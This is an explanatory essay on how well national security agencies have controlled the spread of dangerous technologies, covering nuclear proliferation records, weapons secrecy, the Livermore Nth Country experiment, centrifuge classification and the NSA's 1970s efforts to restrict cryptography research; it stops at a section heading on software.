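# The record of national security agencies in controlling the spread of dangerous technologies

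## What security agencies try to stop and how success is judged

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to states or groups that did not have it. The word is mostly used for nuclear weapons. *Proliferation, Nuclear*, an encyclopedia entry by the historian Alex Wellerstein, uses it for nations acquiring nuclear weapons technology they did not previously have. But since 1945, governments have applied the same idea and many of the same tools to biological weapons, missiles, encryption, computers and, lately, artificial intelligence. The nuclear case is a sensible place to start asking whether control works, because it has a long history and unusually good data.

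### Who does the work

"National security agencies" is a loose term for intelligence services, defence and atomic energy bodies, and the offices that license and police exports. Intelligence services, such as the CIA in the United States and MI6 in Britain, collect information about who is trying to build what and where they are buying the parts. Atomic energy and defence bodies decide which designs and measurements to classify and who may see them. In the United States, the Department of Energy does much of this for nuclear weapons. A company that wants to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad must first apply for a licence from an export-control office, which can refuse.

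Much of what these offices handle is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades can also cut missile parts, so the licensing officer has to judge the buyer as much as the machine, and will sometimes judge wrongly. Smugglers don't apply for licenses, but customs officers, police and navies can still intercept their shipments. Intelligence services and armed forces can go further, using sabotage and open attack. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Carl Robichaud, who spent more than a decade funding work on nuclear security, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023) that the export rules held up partly because they were backed by threats of this kind.

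### The treaty and its inspectors

The main legal barrier is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, which came into force in 1970. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had tested a device before 1967, to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. Under Article II all other members undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or to seek help in making them. In return the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and all members kept access to civilian nuclear technology. Some 190 states belong. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. At the treaty's regular review conference in May 2026, members failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. The conference president called a sentence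 about Iran "a very important reason" for the failure, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. It must promote civilian nuclear energy and also prevent, or at least detect, its military use. Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook chapter, calls these two missions sometimes contradictory. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. A further agreement, the additional protocol, makes a large practical difference by giving inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of the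 182 also had the protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared. The agency works by consent and has no spies of its own, so it often needs a tip from a government's intelligence service before it looks at undeclared sites.

### Harder to get, or less wanted

Supply-side control is any measure that makes a technology harder to get. It works best on a chokepoint, an essential input that few suppliers make. For a nuclear bomb, this is the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235 (weapons typically use about 90 per cent). After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what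 is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Robichaud suggests that computing power is the nearest thing to a chokepoint in AI.

Other measures reduce demand. An ally's promise of protection can do this, and so can a regional pact. For example, all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. Some governments simply conclude that the weapon is not worth having. The distinction between supply and demand is less clear in practice, because export controls add to the cost of a bomb, and a government will consider that cost when deciding whether it wants one.

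### Kennedy's forecast and what happened

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". His warning has become a standard benchmark for judging efforts to control the spread of dangerous technologies.

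It did not happen. By Wellerstein's dates, there were six nuclear-armed states in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. Today there are nine, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

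A count of present owners leaves out everyone who tried and stopped. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, went through the whole nuclear age state by state and found 31 countries that had at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with deliverable weapons. The tenth is South Africa, which built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. (A summary of Bleek's paper on its co-publisher's website gives sixteen programmes, not seventeen. Bleek flags cases that a reasonable person could code differently.)

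Some 14 or 15 countries looked into nuclear weapons and went no further, and six or seven started a programme but never produced a weapon. Less encouragingly, roughly six in ten of the states that started a programme succeeded.

### Why the gap proves little about the agencies

Security agencies can't be credited with the whole difference between the 25 nuclear-armed states in Kennedy's forecast and today's nine, partly because the forecast was conditional. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban treaty, and he qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful". Later that year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground, so the forecast assumed somewhat different conditions from those that followed.

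Kennedy's numbers also went beyond his evidence. Robichaud, relying on the former US security official Peter Lavoy, traces them to a secret study that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Added to the existing four, they make 12. The rest of Kennedy's total were unnamed countries that might follow if the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five. The named list was fairly good, since half the states on it eventually built weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The large group of unnamed countries did not follow.

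Other forecasters did little better. The CIA had once expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's test it listed ten candidates. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired weapons since. Pelopidas (2011) finds that such forecasts share the assumption that the number of nuclear powers will inevitably keep rising, and complains that this assumption continued to shape predictions after research had challenged it. To the extent that the forecasts were too high, the gap between them and the actual number of nuclear states reflects forecasting error.

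Robichaud argues that there are few nuclear states because the vast majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it, with alliances, treaties and a growing norm also discouraging them. The chronology gives him some support. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, six years before the trigger list existed. At the same news conference, Kennedy defended the CoCom list, a schedule of strategic goods that Western allies tried to keep from Communist countries. The export controls of his day were therefore not aimed at most of the states that worried McNamara, since seven of the eight were not Communist.

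Some statistical evidence suggests that the treaty matters too. Kaplow (2022) analysed nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that states hold back as long as others do. If that idea is right, credit is even harder to assign, because an agency that quietly stops one violator may also be discouraging several other countries from pursuing weapons, while one that exposes a violator publicly gives other countries a reason to doubt that the treaty is being followed.

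The agencies may have achieved more than Bleek's data show. If controls deter a government from trying to build a bomb by making it more expensive and raising the risk of getting caught, they have succeeded, but that success doesn't appear in the data. Other successes are recorded only in classified files. A service that has recruited a smuggler's accountant has good reason to keep quiet about it, because publicity would warn the next buyer. Failures also stay hidden, at least until somebody tests a weapon.

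The cases also differ in difficulty. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes states that hedge, sprint, hide or shelter behind a powerful patron, and argues that a state's choice of strategy affects its likelihood of success. An agency with a poor record may just have faced harder opponents.

### Five yardsticks

It helps to judge each control on several measures, since the number of possessors alone cannot show whether it succeeded. The other measures are the years of delay, the added cost, how early anyone detected the programme, and the harm the control itself did.

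People ultimately care about how many possessors a technology has, and for nuclear weapons that number is fairly easy to check. But it has changed so rarely that nobody can use it to judge a particular operation. It also leaves out the two dozen or so countries that, by Robichaud's estimate, keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge, and it doesn't reflect how many weapons each owner has. North Korea counts as one possessor whether it has a single warhead or the 60 or so that SIPRI now estimates it has. The measure can fail altogether for software, because nobody can count the possessors of a program once someone has posted it on the internet.

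Delay is often the more realistic aim. A few years may be enough for a government to fall or a negotiation to succeed, though the delay is worth little if nobody uses it. Measuring delay requires an estimate of when the programme would have finished without interference, and such estimates are unreliable. In 1949 US intelligence judged mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. The estimate was off by nearly four years, so if sabotage had delayed the Soviet programme by two years, analysts could not have detected it.

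Agencies can make a technology more expensive to acquire, force buyers to go through middlemen and increase the risk of exposure. These obstacles ought to matter most to undecided governments and matter much less to a government that has made up its mind. McNamara, after all, expected many more nuclear states because he thought the bomb would get cheaper. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan, talked of being ready to "eat grass or leaves" for a bomb, and Pakistan got one.

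Early detection succeeds if someone learns of a programme while there is still time to act. It can be roughly scored by comparing the date of the first solid warning with the date the weapon was ready. Even an early warning may not stop a programme, because governments can ignore it or lack any means of responding. The law can also limit a warning's effect. The NPT leaves wide room for peaceful enrichment, so a state may come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking any rule that an inspector could cite.

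Assessments of a control can easily omit the harm it does, since the agency that imposes it seldom bears that harm. Exporters lose sales to foreign rivals, and scientists cannot use results that nobody may publish. One control can also damage another. In June 2025 Israel and the United States struck nuclear sites in Iran, and Iranian nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a UN Security Council meeting to readmit his inspectors, who had not had access to key facilities since the 2025 war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By November Iranian legislators were debating whether to leave the NPT, Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The bombing may have delayed Iran's nuclear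 program, but it left inspectors unable to verify the nuclear material that the attackers most wanted to keep out of a weapon.

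## Keeping nuclear weapons knowledge secret

Secrecy is the oldest control on nuclear weapons. American physicists began holding back papers on uranium fission in 1940, two years before the army took over the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing in American journals. He took this as a sign of secret weapons work and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

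### Compartments, and the spies inside them

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. He wanted each person to know only what his own job required. At the peak, about 125,000 people worked for him. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted the dials of machines that separated uranium, and nobody told them what the machines were for. Security officers took employees' fingerprints, checked their pasts and, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, read their mail. Vice President Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the project until he became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945.

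Scientists complained that limits on sharing information between groups slowed them down. They largely got their way at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting for the scientific staff to hear about each other's problems. This probably sped up work on the bomb. It also meant that the laboratory with the whole design had the weakest internal restrictions, and the Soviet Union had at least four sources there.

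Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, was the most useful of the Soviet atomic spies. He had been passing information to Moscow since 1941. When he came to America with the British scientific mission, Groves's officers took Britain's word that he was safe. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist fresh from Harvard, was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, so a background check could reveal little about him. He approached the Soviets himself in late 1944 because he feared an American monopoly. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years in prison. Prosecutors never charged Hall, because the evidence against him came from decrypted Soviet telegrams that the United States did not want to discuss in court.

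The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. In 1951, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had estimated at least 18 months. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, well before US intelligence expected it, was a close copy of the American one. The Soviets tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful, in September 1951. That two-year gap fits the estimates, although building the copy first must have taken up some of the designers' time.

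A nearly complete stolen design saved the Soviet Union less time than it might have, partly because Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, distrusted both his spies and his scientists. He used the stolen papers to check work that most of the scientists had to do for themselves. The larger reason is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, which no document could supply. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that the uranium the Soviets seized in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. By that estimate, the captured ore and metal saved roughly as much time as the spying did.

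### What Washington published and what it locked up

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves supported it because he expected thousands of scientists to start talking, and he wanted to set a clear limit on what they could say. The Smyth Report explained that reactors could make plutonium and that several methods of enriching uranium had worked. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. Knowing which methods had worked could help a rival avoid expensive dead ends. The Soviet Union published a translation within months, in an edition of some 30,000. Groves's staff had also cut a sentence about a problem in the plutonium reactors between the first printing and the second. Soviet readers compared the two and realized from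 the cut that the sentence was important.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made secrecy the default. It created a category called Restricted Data, covering "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of bomb material and its use for power. Documents ordinarily become secret when an official stamps them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret". On its face, the law covers even ideas that a private citizen develops without ever seeing a government document. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

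The Act also barred sharing weapons knowledge with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, calls the project an Anglo-American effort. Roosevelt and Churchill had privately agreed to continue sharing after the war, but few of the congressmen who passed the Act knew this. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own weapon and tested one in October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, as had Fuchs, who helped him until being arrested. In 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress changed the law so that sharing could resume. The exclusion therefore cost Britain money and perhaps delayed its bomb by some years, but it did not change the number of nuclear powers. The Soviet Union had already obtained the bomb's design from Los Alamos when the Act passed.

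### Three physicists and a library

By the early 1960s much of the underlying science had been published, and officials had begun to worry about the "Nth country", the unknown next state to build a bomb. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore in California, one of the two American weapons design centres, asked two new physicists to design a bomb using only public sources. The laboratory wanted to find out how much protection its secrets provided.

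David Dobson had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley on radioactive decay. David Pipkorn had worked on solids under pressure at Illinois. They spent at most half their time on the project. Robert Selden, an army officer with a doctorate on liquid helium, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them knew much that was relevant. Selden recalled that he had never heard of implosion and knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one (Frank 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

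The physicists could read anything unclassified, including a large literature on shock waves, explosives and reactors, and a 1960 report on the Nth country problem by the National Planning Association, a private research group. They could also ask for calculations and experiments, which Livermore staff carried out or simulated using only open information. They had to make these requests in writing so that no expert's reaction could give them a hint. Because of the 1946 Act, the physicists needed security clearances, and their own notebooks were classified.

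The precautions didn't stop every hint. Frank includes Dobson and Selden's list of possible leaks inside the laboratory. In one case a secretary rushed around collecting the notices for a seminar on a particular isotope, because someone had sent them out before they were cleared. The two men concluded that the isotope must be important.

The designers chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They could have submitted a simpler uranium design much sooner, and two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results. The first complete design was ready in December 1965 and the final one a year later. The work took about three person-years, and *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that almost half of that time was spent writing it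 up. On 10 April 1967 the laboratory "tested" the bomb on paper and gave its designers a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

The managers thought the design would have worked. James Frank, the veteran designer who coordinated the experiment, told the pair that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Dobson recalled this in interviews decades later, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that gets government papers declassified. Fulton, in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told State Department colleagues that the design was workable. Eby and Germain were less comfortable. Some of the team's figures differed from the results of Livermore's own computer codes, and the reviewers judged that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8* (2012), also has doubts, but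 offers them as a hunch.

The experiment's rules are a bigger limitation. The physicists were to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so the experiment left out manufacturing. It also left out obtaining plutonium, which the laboratory estimated would cost about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year to run them. Frank ranked the three physicists in the top quarter of American PhDs in the subject. The result is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. It shows that secrecy about basic design could not stop a state that had plutonium, good physicists and a competent explosives industry. That is still a serious finding, and the government has treated it as one. When the Department of Energy released the reports, it blacked out the bibliography, so the list of public books and papers that the team read is secret.

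### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, tested the born-secret rule by planning to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot. Morland had worked out the bomb's basic principle from published sources, plant visits and interviews. He thought secrecy kept the public out of arguments about nuclear weapons, and he wanted to show how little there was to hide.

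The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data and that Morland's use of open sources made no difference. Judge Robert Warren was uneasy about restraining the press, but he worried more about helping another country build a hydrogen bomb, and he granted an injunction in March. To win it, officials had to swear that the article contained real secrets, so any foreign weapons designer following the case learned that Morland was broadly right.

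A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found similar information in reports that officials had declassified by mistake and put on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear documents as a hobby, set out much of the same material in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day because the information was now public, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

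The law still allows the government to classify a citizen's own deductions, and no appeal court has ever ruled on that power. By dropping the case, the government avoided a judgment that might have struck the rule down. Nobody has shown that any state used Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb. Knowing the principle is a small part of building one, and Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing it.

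### What documents leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known case that published secrets do less damage than one might fear. It draws on interviews with American weapons designers. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by doing the work, which documents do not convey. For example, designers have to judge whether a computer model is close enough to reality to trust, and they learn this from older colleagues who have seen predictions fail. Machinists and explosives workers also have tacit knowledge. If this knowledge matters as much as MacKenzie and Spinardi think, a state that steals a blueprint still has to redo much of the original work. The paper also concludes that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if the existing designers retired without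 training successors.

Frank had said something close to this when he introduced the Livermore briefings. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he told officials, but most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding. (In this respect a bomb design differs from an AI model's stolen weights, which a thief can simply run.)

Some evidence supports the argument. The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, the codename for a material used in one of its warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, the old plant was gone, the records were thin and most of the people who knew the process had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that problems making Fogbank had cost $69 million and delayed the warhead's refurbishment by at least a year. But an expense and delay of that size would not much hinder a government that badly wants a bomb. The slow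 pace of the early programmes is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain's Los Alamos veterans needed more than five years to repeat what they had seen done in little over two, but Britain spent much of that time building the reactors and plants to make its plutonium.

The Livermore experiment is mixed evidence on MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. Three novices produced a credible design with no mentors and only written contact with experienced designers, which counts against the argument. But the exercise did not include building the weapon, which would have required much of the tacit skill.

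### Classifying the centrifuge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the barrier has mostly gone. His evidence comes from the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes the heavier uranium-238 outwards, leaving gas richer in uranium-235 near the axis. The centrifuge is used to make bomb material, which is the part of the job that Livermore left out.

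The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges in 1944 because they kept breaking down. Captured German and Austrian scientists solved the problem in the Soviet Union after the war. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012), following Kemp's research, stresses that the solution needed no special materials, only a few changes to the bearings and drive, using engineering that was mostly known by about 1900. One of the captured scientists, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956 and began selling the idea. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia with American government money, and his main reports were unclassified. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, says he got his copy from an Italian on the original mailing list.

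The United States had already sensed the danger in 1954, when it stopped a German firm from selling three weak centrifuges to Brazil (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). The ban depended on the Allied occupation of West Germany and ended soon after the occupation did. Brazil had its centrifuges running in March 1959.

In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to make bomb material with centrifuges. An intermediate country such as Brazil would need six and a half years, and a poor one such as Egypt would need eight, with outside help. A small centrifuge plant would be hard to detect and would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method, gaseous diffusion. According to another AEC memorandum (National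 Security Archive 2012), 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop the technology.

The AEC wanted to classify centrifuge research, but the leading work was being done openly in West Germany and the Netherlands. An American secrecy order would have bound only Americans, so in July 1960 US officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for matching rules. The Germans worried that secrecy would make a civilian programme look like a weapons programme. British experts pointed out that enough information was already public to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make bomb material. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, doubted that it could be done but thought it "worth trying". The governments reached what Burr calls a gentlemen's agreement in 1960 and 1961, after leaks had put the centrifuge on the front page of the *New York Times*. Zippe, as a foreigner, could no longer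 work on his own centrifuge in Virginia and went back to his German employer.

The agreement was strict within its limits. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. The agreement held until the mid-1970s, when A. Q. Khan stole the designs from a Dutch plant for Pakistan.

### How many countries could do it alone

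In the AEC's own trial, which began in 1960, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people worked from Zippe's design. Within 15 months, the team had learned to make every component and had run a working cascade, a set of connected centrifuges. These were skilled people at a major nuclear contractor, so beginners would need at least that long.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, reviewed the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had three to six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's second attempt, in 1979, had ten to twenty people (veterans' counts differ), who enriched uranium in a home-made centrifuge about three years later. Kemp concludes that nearly all states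 could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. He estimates, in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year could cost as little as $20 million and would fit in a school cafeteria.

Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary machine tools became good enough to make the 1960 design. If he is right, secrecy and equipment controls were useful for a couple of decades and have been losing value ever since. The need for tacit knowledge doesn't preserve their value, because a small team can gain the skill by building a cheap machine, watching it fail and building another until it succeeds. Kemp also compared countries that had already worked on the older, inferior type of centrifuge with those that had not. The earlier experience saved an average of 0.3 months,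 but the margin of error was nearly a year either way, so little can be concluded from that figure.

Kemp may overstate how easily a country can build centrifuges on its own. Building a working machine is much easier than building a plant. Brazil's programme eventually grew to more than 100 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005, though Brazil also wanted reactor fuel. Many of the countries he cites as self-reliant, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich and were not trying to hide a bomb programme from foreign intelligence services. The poorer states that did want a bomb mostly looked for help. Pakistan used stolen designs, and Libya and Iran bought from Khan. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, a 2008 Physics Today article that Kemp co-wrote, describes how Iraq's effort floundered until German engineers helped. It would be odd for these governments to pay so much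 and risk exposure if building alone were as easy as Kemp says.

Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining obstacle is management. A state has to know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as places where politics and bureaucracy got in the way. He concedes that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse, so the controls can still hinder badly run governments. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thought the article deserved a wide readership but doubted that it would end a debate among American nuclear specialists that began in 1945. Iran should be the best test, since it had Khan's designs and a capable engineering workforce, but specialists still disagree about whether his deliveries gave it a meaningful head start.

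## Cryptography and the control of published research and software

Officials guarding nuclear secrets had strong legal authority. When American academics took up cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, in the 1970s, no statute made their ideas secret from the moment of creation, so the government had to rely on patent law, export rules, research grants and persuasion.

The agency most concerned was the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects the US government's own. Deciphering is easier when other countries use weak ciphers, so the NSA did not want encryption it couldn't break to spread. For decades, preventing this took little effort. Bobby Ray Inman, the admiral who ran the agency from 1977 to 1981, recalls in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) that the only early buyers of encryption, apart from governments, were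 drug dealers.

Older ciphers were also awkward to use because the sender and the recipient needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver in advance, for example by courier. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each user has two mathematically related keys. Anyone can look up the public key and encrypt a message with it, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it, so two strangers can write to each other securely. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

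The US government had helped to pay for this work through a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant to Rivest, and the NSA had reviewed his proposal without objecting. According to an internal NSA history, the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". British government codebreakers had found the same methods between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. Although nobody leaked them, the secrecy gained only a few years, because researchers in the United States worked the ideas out for themselves.

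### The length of a key

The NSA first had a chance to limit civilian encryption when the government set a standard for it. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a cipher to protect unclassified computer data, and IBM offered one. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. IBM started with 64 bits, the NSA pressed for 48, and they settled on 56. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect in July 1977.

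In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed what the bargaining had been about. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, trying every possible key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits (the NSA's proposal) | 280 trillion | 52 minutes |
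| 56 bits (DES) | 72 million billion | 9 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's starting point) | 18 billion billion | 6½ years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 billion billion years |

An attacker will find the key halfway through on average. The foundation's machine was lucky and found one in 56 hours.

Diffie and Hellman had predicted this in 1977, when they estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find a DES key in about half a day. The NSA was one of the few organisations that could have afforded one. Inman said in 1979 that the charge that the NSA had weakened the standard was "totally false", which Stanford Magazine calls misleading, if not incorrect. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a Senate committee had found in 1978 that the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but did not tamper with the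 algorithm. Later research mostly supports this finding. The algorithm resisted a method of attack that academics published only around 1990. IBM had known of the method in the 1970s and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request.

### A letter, two patents and a grant

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was organising a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography might break the arms export regulations. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

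Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned him that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak, but on the lawyer's advice they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. Nobody was prosecuted, and the letter got the subject into the *New York Times*.

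The NSA next used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which had more legal force. The act lets a defence agency have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the idea. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he discussed the device with anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

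A second order stopped Carl Nicolai and his partners from selling a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that would have cost about $100. Time magazine reported that the NSA had first offered the inventors research contracts and then consultancies, which they refused. The agency's specialists disagreed about the order. Howard Rosenblum, a deputy director, pointed out that so many public systems used the technique that it was "too late to try to close the door", according to a declassified NSA article that a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The division that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman sided with it.

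Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months. Inman called the order on Davida's work a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in print. He also conceded that nobody could have issued an order if Davida had simply published in a journal. The Act was therefore poorly suited to the NSA's problem, because it covered inventors who applied for patents but not academics who only published their work.

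Secrecy orders continued after the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives Patent Office figures showing that 6,471 orders were in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 356 of them issued that year. The Navy and the Air Force asked for most of the new orders, and the NSA asked for two. Inventors have little recourse. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and that the Defense Department had received only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders.

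The agency also tried to influence research grants. In April 1977 two NSA officials told Fred Weingarten, who managed computing grants at the NSF, that a presidential directive gave the agency control over cryptographic work. He had already asked the foundation's lawyers, who knew of no such rule. Weingarten agreed to send the NSA proposals for comment, but he would not accept reviews that amounted to "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund part of his research, because the NSA wanted to pay for it instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results. After another round of press coverage he got his NSF grant, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying.

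### Papers sent in for review

Inman wanted powers over cryptography like those the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear data. His lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for offenders. Congress showed no interest. He then argued his case in public, which no NSA director had done before, and this led to talks with university representatives.

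A nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who objected could appeal to a five-member committee with two members chosen by the NSA. Nobody had to take part or comply. Hellman voted for the plan, and Davida cast the only vote against it, partly because he expected a voluntary system to become compulsory.

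By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein doubted that the model would work in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency with the expertise to judge them. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman recalls that the system lasted about a decade, then broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It can't have kept much secret, given how rarely the NSA objected, but it did get the agency and researchers talking.

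### Software as a munition

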